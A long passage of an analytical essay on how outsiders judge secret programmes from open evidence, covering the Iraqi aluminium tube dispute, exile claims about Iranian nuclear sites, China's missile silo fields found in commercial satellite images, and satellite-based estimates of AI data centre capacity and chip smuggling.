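| Tubes Iraq ordered in 2000 | 900 mm | 81 mm | 3.3 mm |
| Rocket tubes Iraq bought in the 1980s | 900 mm | 81 mm | 3.3 mm |
| Rotor in a Zippe-type centrifuge | under about 400 mm at this diameter | 58 to 100 mm | 0.3 to about 1 mm |
| Rotor in an old Beams-type centrifuge | 1,016 mm | about 90 mm | 6.3 mm |

Iraq had declared 160,000 of the older tubes after the 1991 Gulf War, and inspectors had seen thousands of them. To turn a new tube into a Zippe-type rotor, Iraqi engineers would have had to cut it to less than half its length, shave off about two-thirds of the wall's thickness and probably remove the protective coating. The resulting machine would have been far worse than the designs Iraq was working on before 1991, which had rotors of special steel or carbon fibre. By the CIA's estimate, Iraq would have needed 25,000 of these machines to make enough uranium for two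 bombs a year.

Those machines would also have required 25,000 upper and 25,000 lower bearings and 50,000 end caps, many made of materials that Iraq could not legally import. Nobody had detected orders for these parts, even though Iraq had been careless enough to let its agents look for tubes on the internet.

Several simple errors sustained the CIA's theory that Iraq's tubes were for centrifuges. Brookings' *Technical Difficulties* describes how military intelligence analysts listed the Zippe rotor's wall as 2.8 mm thick, close to the thickness of Iraq's tubes, when the published design had a wall of roughly 1 mm. The wrong figure went into the official intelligence estimate of October 2002. The army's rocket specialists did not know the dimensions of Iraq's own rocket. In early September 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian original, but the agency refused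 because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

In the October estimate, the agencies in effect voted on the dispute. Most sided with the CIA, though few of them knew much about centrifuges. The Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the tubes. The Energy Department had correctly identified them as rocket parts, but it still believed, wrongly and on other grounds, that Iraq was restarting its nuclear programme.

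### The dispute in the newspapers

The Washington Times had mentioned the tubes in July 2002 but called them stainless steel, and few people paid attention. A front-page New York Times story by Judith Miller and Michael Gordon on 8 September had much more influence. Unnamed officials told them that the tubes were for centrifuges and that no other explanation was likely. That same day Vice-President Dick Cheney and Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, discussed the tubes on television. Rice said they were really suited only to nuclear weapons programmes and added, "We don't want the smoking gun to be a mushroom cloud." The newspaper and the politicians were drawing on the same analysis, though viewers who had read the paper that morning could easily have taken the television appearances as confirmation. Rice's staff had heard almost a year earlier that the government's best nuclear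 experts doubted that analysis.

Albright told Miller about the doubts. Her second article, on 13 September, reported that experts disagreed, but it quoted no critics and quoted an official who said that the best technical experts backed the CIA. Albright considered this nearly the opposite of the truth. He wrote his own account, which the Washington Post covered on 19 September. Government scientists were nervous about talking to him, and one called anonymously to say that he was on the right track.

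Knight Ridder, a chain of mostly regional newspapers, gave the disagreement more prominence. On 4 October its reporter Jonathan Landay wrote that a newly released CIA report exposed a sharp split among intelligence experts over Iraq's nuclear efforts. The chain had no paper in Washington or New York, and its reporting had much less influence than that of the New York Times.

Barstow, Broad and Gerth (2004) found in the New York Times article *How the White House Embraced Disputed Arms Intelligence* that the tubes had been the only physical evidence the United States could show for a revived Iraqi bomb programme. Cheney had called them "irrefutable evidence".

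### A true denial that few believed

In November 2002 the UN Security Council gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to comply with its disarmament obligations. On 7 December Iraq submitted a declaration of about 12,000 pages, in which it maintained that it had no banned weapons or weapons programmes. It also told the IAEA, as it had in 1996, that the 81 mm tubes were for rockets.

The declaration was true on its central point. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had not tried to restart it. The team found no evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad since then. It also found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons, apart from old munitions. However, Iraq had been breaking the import rules for years, and Saddam Hussein still hoped to revive the nuclear programme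 once sanctions ended.

Yet it was reasonable to distrust Iraq's denial. Before the 1991 war, US intelligence thought Iraq would not have a bomb until the late 1990s. After the war, inspectors discovered a nuclear programme far larger than any intelligence agency had estimated. Iraq had tried to hide it by moving documents and equipment around the country, and it admitted to enriching uranium only when inspectors confronted it with evidence. It kept concealing parts of the work until 1995, when Hussein Kamil, who had run the cover-up, defected. In 1998 Iraq stopped cooperating with inspections altogether. A government with this record would have denied having a nuclear programme in 2002 whether or not it had one, so the denial alone was almost no evidence that Iraq had none.

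But the declaration also contained claims that inspectors could test. If the tubes were for rockets, there should have been a rocket factory, drawings, older tubes of the same size and a reason to order more. The inspectors found all of these. By 27 January 2003 they had carried out 139 inspections at 106 places, according to UN News (2003), and ElBaradei told the Security Council that the tubes seemed consistent with rockets. Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, nevertheless told the council on 5 February that most American experts thought the tubes were for centrifuges. He dismissed the alternative as the view of "other experts, and the Iraqis themselves". Houston Wood, a centrifuge specialist who had doubted the CIA's theory since 2001, later said this was like a slap in the face.

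ElBaradei gave a firmer answer on 7 March. The IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq* reports that after 218 inspections at 141 sites, the agency had found "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived nuclear weapons programme. Inspectors had found no sign of nuclear work in the buildings that satellite images showed Iraq had built or repaired since 1998. They had also established that documents describing a uranium purchase from Niger were not authentic. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq less than two weeks later.

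The exact specifications that had puzzled Powell came from Iraq's attempts to fix its rockets, which scattered badly when fired. Committees kept revising the design, and engineers with a demanding boss and no time to find the real fault tightened the measurements in the hope that this would help. Iraq also needed more tubes. It had stored its old ones outdoors, where they corroded, and it salvaged fewer than 20,000 of the 160,000. By the end of 2002 only about 7,000 good ones were left, less than a year's supply for a factory that was making about 50 rockets a day. The Iraq Survey Group admitted that the explanation for the specifications was incomplete, since Iraq was also accepting lower-quality tubes made at home. It still judged that rockets explained the purchases best and found no evidence of a plan to use the tubes in centrifuges.

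### What the tubes were worth as evidence

The CIA spent much of its effort on whether the tubes could work in a centrifuge. Even the Energy Department agreed that they could, with enough alteration. But the likelihood ratio also depends on how probable the order would have been if Iraq had no nuclear programme, and it would have been very probable. Iraq had a rocket that took tubes of exactly this size and was running out of them, so it would have wanted more whether or not it was also working on a bomb. The ratio was therefore close to 1, and the order should have barely changed an analyst's opinion.

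The tubes' tight specifications were a little odd for rockets, so one can argue for a likelihood ratio slightly above 1 in favor of centrifuges. The lack of any sign that Iraq was buying bearings and end caps was stronger evidence in the other direction. A country building 25,000 centrifuges would very probably have left some trace of buying the other parts, while a country building rockets would have left none.

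An analyst who already thought Iraq was probably rebuilding its programme could reasonably have kept that view after seeing the tubes, as the Energy Department did. The mistake was to treat the tubes as fresh proof. Analysts already had grounds for suspicion from the memory of 1991 before the order turned up, and they should not have counted that memory again when they interpreted the order.

The exiles' report about Natanz was very strong evidence, because an invented address would almost never have led to a real enrichment plant. Even at the time, outsiders could see that it was stronger than the evidence from Iraq's tubes. Albright's institute could buy a photograph of the site and the IAEA could ask to go there, but a photograph of the tubes in a Jordanian warehouse could not show their intended use. To learn that, outsiders had to rely on people who had seen the classified analysis,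 and most of those willing to talk to reporters in September 2002 worked for an administration trying to win support for a war. The IAEA's files contained facts suggesting that the tubes were for rockets, but few newspaper readers knew that.

### Exile groups as sources

The sources' motives do not explain which claim was true, because the NCRI wanted to overthrow its government as much as the Iraqi exiles wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The October 2002 estimate used two sources connected to the Iraqi National Congress, the best-known Iraqi exile group, and the CIA later concluded that both were fabricators. One described mobile laboratories for biological weapons, and the other reported the possible construction of a new nuclear facility. The CIA thought afterwards that the group's sources had little effect on its overall judgments. Reports of mobile laboratories are hard to check with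 photographs because the laboratories have no fixed location.

Claims that name a specific site can also be wrong. The NCRI continued to announce secret sites after Natanz, but its later record was much poorer. In October 2003 inspectors visited an industrial complex at Kolahdouz, in western Tehran, where the group had reported enrichment work. They saw none, and their samples showed no sign of nuclear material. In April 2005 an IAEA official told Kerr that none of the group's subsequent reports had produced a smoking gun (*Exiles and Iran Intel*).

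In February 2015 the NCRI announced that Iran was enriching uranium deep under a site in Tehran that the group called Lavizan-3. Baxter (2015), in *Background on False Lavizan-3 Story*, checked this claim against a decade of satellite pictures. He found no electrical substation or high-voltage line, no entrance for lorries and no trace of the digging that a large underground hall would have required. Snow lay evenly on the ground in winter, although warm air from ventilation shafts should have melted some of it. The group had also emphasised a lead-lined door, but Baxter noted that this would be pointless because a few sheets of paper can stop the alpha particles that uranium gives off. Lewis and a colleague then found someone who had been inside and confirmed Iran's explanation that the place made identity documents.

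In May 2025 Fox News reported the NCRI's allegation that a supposed chemical company in Semnan province was extracting tritium, a form of hydrogen that can boost a nuclear explosion. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, replied that Israel was now using "Saddam's Iranian henchmen", according to Iran International. JNS's *Iranian uranium enrichment continues together with US talks* notes that observers were sceptical. Scepticism was a sensible starting point given the NCRI's record since 2002, though the group had again named a site that others could examine.

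## China's missile silo fields, 2021

In the summer of 2021, researchers in the United States found three large fields of missile silos in the deserts of northern China. No one had told them where to look, whereas the analysts who looked for Natanz in 2002 had directions from an exile group. A silo is an underground shaft that holds a missile ready for launch, and the new fields have 320 of them. At the time of the discovery, China had about 20 other silos for its intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), along with about 100 ICBM launchers on trucks.

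### How researchers knew what to look for

The search began with silos that analysts had already identified near Jilantai in Inner Mongolia, where China's Rocket Force, the military branch that runs its land-based missiles, has a training area. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists, which estimates the size of nuclear arsenals, spent two years mapping the area. He checked free images from Europe's Sentinel satellites, which are updated every five days, and bought much sharper commercial ones when a new structure appeared. By February 2021 he had found 16 silos under construction, 2.2 to 4.4 km apart, as he reported in the federation's *China's Expanding Missile Training Area*. Builders covered the holes with sheds or, more recently, with what looked like inflatable domes. Kristensen thought that China might build a couple of silo clusters elsewhere, which turned out to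 be a large underestimate.

Jeffrey Lewis, who had disputed the exiles' account of how they found Natanz, worked at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California. He and some friends in Washington had heard rumours that China was building silos faster than outsiders realised. Lewis and Stein (2021) described the search for them in a podcast, *Nuclear Silos in the Chinese Desert*. Lewis suggested that Decker Eveleth, an undergraduate who had been his summer intern, look into it. Eveleth studied the domes at Jilantai and searched images of China for more, at one point dividing Inner Mongolia into a grid and checking it block by block. He found more near Yumen, in Gansu province.

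The domes covering the silos made the search possible because they were large enough to spot in images from the satellite company Planet. Planet photographs almost everywhere nearly every day, but each pixel covers a square three metres across. A silo lid like those at Jilantai, about six metres wide, would fill about three pixels, while a dome covers 4,125 square metres, or more than 450 pixels. The domes hid the details of the silos but revealed their location. Sharper images are impractical for a wide search because each covers only about 80 square kilometres, and a single complete picture of China would take some 120,000 of them.

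After Eveleth found the domes, Lewis asked Planet for sharp images of the most important spots. Lewis and Eveleth (2021) reported in *Chinese ICBM Silos* that some images showed circular pits before the domes went up. Others showed what looked like underground control centres, each with cable trenches running to ten silos. The Washington Post (2021) published the discovery on 30 June, with a count of 119 silos.

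Matt Korda, a colleague of Kristensen's, then spotted a second field near Hami in Xinjiang, 380 km to the north-west. When the Federation of American Scientists' *China Is Building A Second Nuclear Missile Silo Field* came out on 26 July, builders had put up only 14 domes and cleared the ground for another 19 silos. Korda and Kristensen estimated from the outline of the grid that the field would eventually have about 110 silos.

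Roderick Lee found the third field, near Ordos in Inner Mongolia, using free Sentinel images, according to The War Zone's *Strategic Command Boss Encourages People To Keep Looking*. Lee worked at the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, but he was still an outside observer of China's programme. The institute published his finding on 12 August.

| Field | Work began | First public report | Silos in first report | Silos by 2026 |
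|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yumen | March 2020 | 30 June 2021 | 119 | 120 |
| Hami | February or March 2021 | 26 July 2021 | about 110 (projected) | 110 |
| Ordos | April or May 2021 | 12 August 2021 | at least 29 | 90 |

Outsiders took about fifteen months to notice Yumen, five to notice Hami and three or four to notice Ordos. They got faster partly because they had learned what a silo field looked like. The starting dates for Hami and Ordos come mainly from Kristensen and Korda (2021). The first Ordos count comes from *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered* (Bugos and Masterson, 2021), and the latest totals come from *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026).

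### Dating the work and widening the search

Analysts searching for a known pattern can miss things that look slightly different. Lewis and Eveleth first thought all the work at Yumen had started after February 2021, then found earlier construction they had overlooked and moved the start date back to March 2020. The first 11 shelters were solid sheds, which are easier to miss when looking for domes.

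Radar images support the earlier date. James Lewis, an imagery analyst at the defence company L3Harris (not the Lewis who helped find the field), compared Sentinel radar images of the Yumen area taken between July 2020 and July 2021. Radar works through cloud, and it picked up vehicle tracks that would have been very hard to see in ordinary photographs. According to SpaceNews (2021), the roads between the silos gradually appeared as dark lines.

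In *A Geospatial Strategy to Locate Future Chinese ICBM Silo Fields*, Faust (2022) measured the terrain at the three sites and searched for parts of China with similar features: bare or scrubby ground, a slope of less than two degrees, at least 25 metres of soil above the bedrock, and a railway within 81 km. He identified eight promising areas. Faust assumed that the next field would resemble the last three, and his method excluded much of south-western China because it has few railways. Kristensen and colleagues still listed only three such fields in 2026.

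### Was it a wind farm?

Some Chinese media suggested that the sites were wind farms. This was worth checking because Yumen is well known for its wind power, and turbines also stand in regular rows. A countrywide search for grids of dots will turn up some innocent ones. The Federation of American Scientists found one site with similar but much shorter spacing, and sharper images showed that it was for windmills.

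The Yumen silo field has a military base in the middle, bunkers wired to groups of ten sites, and more than a hundred domes identical to those at a missile training area. A wind farm needs none of these, although there are turbines near the silos, which James Lewis saw in his radar study. The domes alone did not prove that China was hiding something, because builders had a practical reason to cover their work. Winter temperatures around Jilantai fall below −25°C, and concrete can crack if it freezes while setting.

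The best evidence came that autumn, when crews began taking the domes down. By the time the Federation of American Scientists published *A Closer Look at China's Missile Silo Construction*, crews had uncovered more than 40 sites, including at least 29 at Yumen. The images showed what looked like silo hatches on low mounds, with wide curved roads for missile trucks. Korda and Kristensen still called the silos "suspected" and warned against confirmation bias. There is now no serious case that the sites were wind farms.

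### Were the silos meant to stay empty?

A silo costs much less than a missile, so a country can build many silos and leave most of them empty. In the late 1970s the United States planned to move 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters, so that the Soviet Union wouldn't know where they were and would have to hit every shelter to destroy them all. China studied the idea in the 1980s and settled for a simpler method, digging shallow holes disguised as silos.

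Jeffrey Lewis leaned strongly towards this "shell game" explanation for Yumen, while Eveleth was neutral. Lewis's main evidence was the layout. China had previously put its silos far apart, but those at Yumen were about 3 km from one another, much as in the MX plan. This is suggestive but fairly weak evidence, because the silos in any large field must be far enough apart that one warhead cannot destroy two.

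The size of the buildup depended heavily on how many silos would hold missiles and how many warheads each missile would carry. Lewis calculated on the podcast that Yumen would have 36 warheads if it held 12 missiles with three warheads each, and 1,200 if it held 120 missiles with ten each. The images were consistent with both figures, and War on the Rocks noted that analysts could not tell from overhead whether every silo would get a missile.

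The Pentagon has since provided some evidence against the most extreme version of the shell game. In its latest annual report on China's military, released on 23 December 2025, it said China had probably put missiles in more than 100 of the 320 silos. Korda (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* that his team had not found enough evidence in commercial images to corroborate this, and suggested that the Pentagon might be relying on human sources or intercepted communications. Kristensen and colleagues later checked images from several companies and saw no widespread missile loading.

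Analysts' failure to see missiles being loaded is only weak evidence against the Pentagon's account. If loading a missile takes a day and analysts get a sharp image of each silo once a month, they would expect to catch about three loadings in a hundred. Analysts did see more than 30 silos at Yumen under new covers in April and May 2024, but the covers were too low for loading missiles. Kristensen and colleagues think crews were repairing faulty silo lids, a problem US intelligence had blamed on corruption.

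If the Pentagon is right, roughly a third of the silos have missiles. China could be filling the rest gradually, or it could plan to leave them empty so that an attacker can't tell which silos hold missiles. The Federation of American Scientists seems to expect China to fill nearly all of the silos. In the table *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026*, Kristensen and colleagues assign 150 warheads to the silos, which they estimate is about half the eventual number.

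### Who knew first

The Good Authority article *Commercial satellites — not U.S. intelligence — revealed China's missile program* is right that the public learned of the silo fields from commercial satellite images. But it also says that US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, had probably known about the sites long before. The Heritage Foundation's *Why Isn't the Government Telling Us About Chinese Nuclear Weapons?* goes further, arguing that the government "surely knew" for months. That is an inference from the quality of American spy satellites, and nobody has released a document showing when US intelligence agencies first saw the fields at Yumen or Hami.

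Good evidence supports the inference. Early in 2021 Admiral Charles Richard, the head of Strategic Command, said that China's stockpile would probably double, "if not triple or quadruple", within a decade. In April he told Congress that a "breathtaking expansion" was under way and that intelligence estimates needed updating every week. On the podcast, Lewis had been unsure whether the silos could explain earlier American warnings, since he thought work had begun only after February 2021. The corrected date means the silos could explain warnings made from the spring of 2020 onwards, but not the May 2019 forecast by the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency that the stockpile would at least double. He made that forecast ten months before work at Yumen began, so he must have had other evidence.

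The rumours that reached Lewis may also have started with people who had seen classified images. The clearest evidence concerns the third field, at Ordos. On 12 August, the day Lee's finding came out, Pentagon officials told The Washington Times (2021) that US intelligence had identified the field in the past several weeks. Richard told a conference the same day that anyone who enjoyed looking at satellite images of China should "keep looking".

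Strategic Command had already responded to the Hami discovery on 28 July, writing on Twitter that "The public has discovered what we have been saying all along", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. warns China is building more nuclear missile silos* (2021). This was only partly true, because officials had said publicly that China would have many more warheads, but not that it was building hundreds of silos, or where. The images of Yumen also gave the public evidence it could examine for itself, which Richard's forecast had not.

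Washington may have kept quiet to protect its intelligence methods or to avoid public pressure to confront China. Protecting its methods does not fully explain the silence, because the government could have published commercial images without revealing anything about its own satellites. Lee's institute did almost exactly that with the third field.

If the rumours did come from US intelligence, then it influenced Lewis and Eveleth's decision to search, but their evidence was independent of it. Eveleth still had to find the silos, and the images would have shown the same thing whoever had started the rumours.

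### Warheads and motives

The first reports were very accurate about the number of silos at Yumen and Hami, but less accurate about what would go in them. In 2021 most analysts expected the DF-41, a large missile that can carry several warheads. The Washington Times calculated that China could have more than 4,000 warheads on its DF-41s alone if each carried ten. Korda and Kristensen gave a range of 415 to more than 875 warheads for all of China's ICBMs, depending on whether the new ones carried one warhead or three. The Pentagon now says that the silos have missiles of the smaller DF-31 type. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that each of these carries one warhead, and that China has 409 warheads for all its ICBMs, including those for the silos.

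They estimate that China has about 620 warheads in total, which seems to match the Pentagon's figure of "low 600s" through 2024. The estimate doesn't independently confirm that figure, because they say they can reach the Pentagon's total only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos, and they haven't been able to confirm from images that those silos are in use.

The Pentagon says China's production of nuclear warheads slowed in 2024, but it still expects China to have more than 1,000 by 2030. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that China added only about 20 warheads in 2025, according to El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030* (2026). At that rate, China would have about 700 by 2030.

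American forecasts of China's arsenal have been both too low and too high. General Anthony Cotton, who succeeded Richard, said in 2025 that China had "outpaced every previous estimate that we've made" (quoted in Schneider 2026, *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*). That may be true of recent estimates, but in 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994, and in 1999 it projected more than 460 by 2020. The Pentagon's figure for 2020 was in the low 200s. Richard's forecast of a doubling or more has been much more accurate. The stockpile had roughly tripled by 2024 by the Pentagon's count, but has not quite doubled by that of the Federation of American Scientists, which started from a higher figure of 350 in 2021.

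These numbers don't show why China built the silos. Korda and Kristensen listed nine possible motives, including surviving a first strike, getting past American missile defences, launching faster and gaining prestige. The sites are beyond the range of US conventional cruise missiles, which is consistent with wanting to protect the force. But a country that wanted to coerce its neighbours with nuclear threats, as Richard believed China did, would also want its missiles to survive. He told the conference that China's reasons didn't matter, only what it would be able to do. That is a sensible rule for a military planner, but a negotiator seeking limits would need to know whether China was mainly worried about missile defences, as Lewis argued, or wanted a larger arsenal in any case.

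### What China has said

China did not answer the Washington Post's questions about Yumen in June 2021. Asked about Hami on 30 July, its foreign ministry said it was not aware of the situation. Hu Xijin, the editor of the state-owned Global Times, accused American institutions and media of hyping the reports to put pressure on China, but also wrote that China must build up its nuclear deterrent. Five years later, Kristensen and colleagues wrote that the Chinese government "has not denied—and has barely acknowledged" the fields.

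China has come closest to officially disclosing the silos at a parade in Beijing on 3 September 2025, where the army displayed a vehicle carrying a canister marked DF-31BJ. The J probably stands for *jing*, or "well", the Chinese military's word for a silo. This suggests that China has a version of the DF-31 for silos, but the display did not reveal where the silos are or how many there are.

China's official statements have stayed general. In a late 2025 white paper on arms control, China said that it "never has and never will engage in any nuclear arms race", according to the Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*. Taiwan News reported that when journalists asked about the 100 loaded silos that December, the Chinese embassy in Washington replied that China kept its nuclear forces at the minimum level its security required. China has never said what that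 minimum is, so observers can't infer the size of its arsenal from the reply.

The outsiders' lead over American confirmation was short. Strategic Command's tweet came four weeks after the Yumen report and two days after the Hami report, and Richard spoke openly of both fields on 12 August. The lead over China's own disclosure of Yumen was four years and two months if the parade counts as official. Otherwise, China had still not disclosed the field by July 2026, more than five years after the report.

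## AI chips and data centres, 2023 to 2026

AI data centres are buildings or campuses full of computers, and the largest hold hundreds of thousands of specialised AI chips. China has barely acknowledged its missile silos, but companies usually announce their data centres, often before they start building. Outside observers therefore mostly try to find out how large the sites are, whether they are running and who uses them. Chip smuggling is much closer to a traditional secret buildup, because the United States restricts the export of advanced AI chips to China and the people who ship them there anyway have strong reasons to hide it.

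Observers usually measure computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. A chip that does the same kind of arithmetic twice as fast as an H100 counts as two.

### From cooling fans to chips

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, publishes estimates for 96 data centres, most of them in the United States. Its *Methodology* explains how researchers estimate the number of chips, starting from a news story.

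Researchers usually begin their search for a data centre with a company announcement, a press report, a social media post or somebody else's database. For example, they learned of Amazon data centres in Mississippi from The New York Times. Knowing only the county, they searched satellite images for freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings by their resemblance to those at an Amazon site in Indiana. The search for China's missile silo fields worked in much the same way. Researchers sometimes find sites by chance, as when they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for one of Meta's.

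From above, a data centre can look a lot like a warehouse, so Epoch's researchers look for three features that warehouses don't have together: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Free Sentinel images are sharp enough to show when builders clear the land and finish the roof. To count the fans, the researchers need images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less.

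Permits can provide details that are missing from images. Backup generators usually burn diesel, so an American data centre normally needs an air quality permit. The application lists the generators and their power, and may include blueprints, the owner's name and the number of buildings planned.

The cooling equipment is so useful because nearly all the electricity that goes into a computer comes out as heat. Epoch fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. With it, researchers can estimate what a unit can handle from its type, its size and its fans. They then calculate:

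IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment can draw. The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies, which the cooling units also have to remove. A second formula converts power to chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overheads)

These overheads cover the rest of each server and the network that connects the servers. Researchers rarely know which chips the servers contain, so they infer the type from what the owner was buying about three months earlier.

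One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, provides a check on the cooling model. It has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, from which the model calculates a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the site gives the flow of cooling water, which converts to about 212 MW. But Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the IT power of each building there at only 79 MW, so even an accurate estimate of cooling capacity does not show how much power the computers use.

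Epoch's analysis suggests that its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. The researchers adjusted their model to fit the cases they could check, so it may be less accurate for unfamiliar designs. They first estimated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin, which was implausibly high for a building of that size, because they had mistaken one type of cooling equipment for another.

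### Huawei's campus at Horinger

Huawei has built one of China's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. The company announced the campus, so only its size was in doubt. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* tracks construction from October 2023, when builders began clearing the land after an official ceremony.

The researchers looked for signs of use to decide when each building started running. Spinning fans leave coloured smears in satellite images, and working cooling towers can give off visible vapour. In March 2026 one building had its towers but no vapour, and a crane still stood over it, so they did not count it as fully running. By May the fans were turning and cars were parked outside. A third building followed in August.

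Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish report on Epoch's findings, gives some of the numbers behind the estimate. Four of the buildings have dense cooling, with a combined capacity of 286 MW. That figure is roughly consistent with the capacities of the substation (304 MW) and the backup generators (230 MW).

Epoch then assumes that about 76% of the racks are in use. This gives about 217 MW for the four buildings, close to the 216 MW that Epoch expects when the fourth one opens. The three already running account for 170 MW. From Huawei's chip sales, Epoch infers that these three hold about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C has about 0.76 times the computing power of an H100, and the total is roughly 81,000 H100-equivalents.

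If the usual error applies, the true IT power is probably between 121 and 238 MW, and the computing power between about 58,000 and 113,000 H100-equivalents. The share of racks assumed to be filled, 76%, is a weak point because it is a reported average for the whole Horinger development zone. If Huawei has filled all its racks, the campus has about a third more computing power than Epoch estimates.

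In November 2026 Epoch AI compared Horinger with Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which has more computing power than any other data centre Epoch AI tracks.

| | Huawei Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| IT power | 170 MW | 946 MW |
| H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 1,112,000 |
| Power per H100-equivalent | 2.1 kW | 0.85 kW |

Horinger has about 18% of the power of Colossus 2 but only 7% of the computing power, because Huawei's chips need about two and a half times as much electricity for the same work. An observer who compared only the substations would have badly overestimated Huawei's computing power. Even at the top of the error range, Horinger would have only about a tenth of Colossus 2's computing power.

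### What the images leave out

Epoch estimates that its list covers 46% of the AI computing power in use worldwide, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Most of the rest is probably not secret. There are many data centres under 100 MW that nobody has written about, and together they could hold a lot of computing power. Some larger buildings are also hard to assess. Amazon's standard design, for example, can house tens of thousands of chips without any obvious fans outside.

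Dates are also approximate. Epoch AI notes that sharp images of a site arrive irregularly, so the site may already have reached 1.2 or 1.5 GW by the time researchers see that it has passed 1 GW.

A photograph also cannot identify who is using a data centre. AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing power from Oracle, Amazon and others, and the contracts for a given site are often secret. It is even harder to determine what the chips are used for, since a company can use the same ones to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. Information about users and their purposes tends to come from people. Bloomberg's sources said that the Chinese company DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a site in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode (2026). They added that DeepSeek meant to use the chips to run its models and had no current plans to train on them.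 Satellite images could not have revealed this plan, and DeepSeek could change it without moving any chips.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study AI computing power, argued in late 2024 that satellite images were of limited use for tracking it because they reveal little about the number and type of chips or the power in use. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that images cannot show the chips inside a building, but argues that they are still good for following construction and roughly estimating capacity. For Colossus, an older site in Memphis, Epoch's cooling method gave a range of about 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW. A range that wide can distinguish a giant site from a medium-sized one, but it could not show that a company had understated its capacity by a quarter.

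### Company schedules and satellite photographs

Images are much better at testing what companies say about construction. In April 2025 Khazna, a data centre builder in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures of its new site in Ajman were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found that the foundations were still unfinished less than three weeks before the announcement. What looked like the steelwork was only nearing completion around August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but by April it had also pushed back its target for opening, from the third quarter of 2025 to December 2026 for the initial phase.

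Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* recounts an April 2026 Financial Times report of a similar pattern across the United States. SynMax, a company that analyses satellite images, found that nearly 40% of the data centre projects due that year were at risk of finishing late. These included projects for Microsoft and OpenAI that might miss their dates by three months or more. SynMax used the images to track each site's progress, from clearing the land to laying foundations, and compared it with normal building times in the industry.

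One of the sites was a ten-building, 1.4 GW campus in Shackelford County, Texas. A developer was building it for Oracle, which would equip it for OpenAI. The developer had promised the first building for the second half of 2026. in.gr's *Οι καθυστερήσεις στα data centers μπλοκάρουν την επέκταση της AI* (2026), a Greek account of the investigation, says that by early April the builders had cleared land for six buildings but only one showed signs of development. SynMax thought the first building would be ready in December at the earliest.

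*Des images satellites et prises par des drones révèlent d'importants retards* reports that OpenAI said construction was on schedule and would speed up, and that Oracle said the same of every data centre it was developing for OpenAI. SynMax, however, considered 2027 more realistic for Shackelford County, according to the same article. The article also reports that only one building was going up at another OpenAI site, in Milam County, though the developer there said the project was on track to be one of the fastest of its kind.

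The photographs are strong evidence of how much the builders had done by April, but the 40% is a forecast. It assumes the builders would continue at a normal pace, and a rich customer in a hurry can pay for extra shifts. A building delivered in December would also have met the promise for Shackelford County. But more than a dozen industry executives told the Financial Times that shortages of workers, power and equipment were delaying projects. Sightline Climate, another data company, had warned in February that as many as half of the world's data centre projects due in 2026 could face delays. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that up to 11 GW of the capacity due in 2026 showed no sign of construction, although such projects typically take 12 to 18 months to build. The companies' denials contained nothing an outsider could check, so they should not have changed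 a reader's mind much.

Even a finished building may be idle. SynMax describes a 50 MW unit at Vineland that had a reported start date of October 2025. When a drone with a thermal camera flew over it, the cooling units were installed but cold. SynMax sells this kind of survey and picks examples that flatter it, but the cold equipment is strong evidence that the unit was idle.

Companies in these cases had investors and customers to impress, so they had a motive to overstate their progress, as Hitler did when he claimed parity in the air. They may also understate things that regulators or neighbours would object to. In 2024 xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines to power its Colossus data centre. Photographs from a flight for an environmental law group showed 35 by the spring of 2025. After public complaints xAI began removing the extra turbines, and an image from that October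 shows 12.

In 2026 Tom's Hardware covered a report that Z.ai, a Chinese AI company, had switched on a 1 GW data centre that used only Chinese chips. The source did not disclose the location, so observers had no site to photograph, but they could still compare the claim with the supply of chips. If the data centre used chips like those at Horinger, it would need roughly half a million of them, and Huawei shipped only about 812,000 in all of the previous year. Z.ai more likely had a 1 GW power supply and far fewer than half a million chips.

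### Counting smuggled chips

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research group, judged in late 2023 that smuggling was still fairly small but would probably grow. In 2024, reporters from the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and The Information found that it was widespread.

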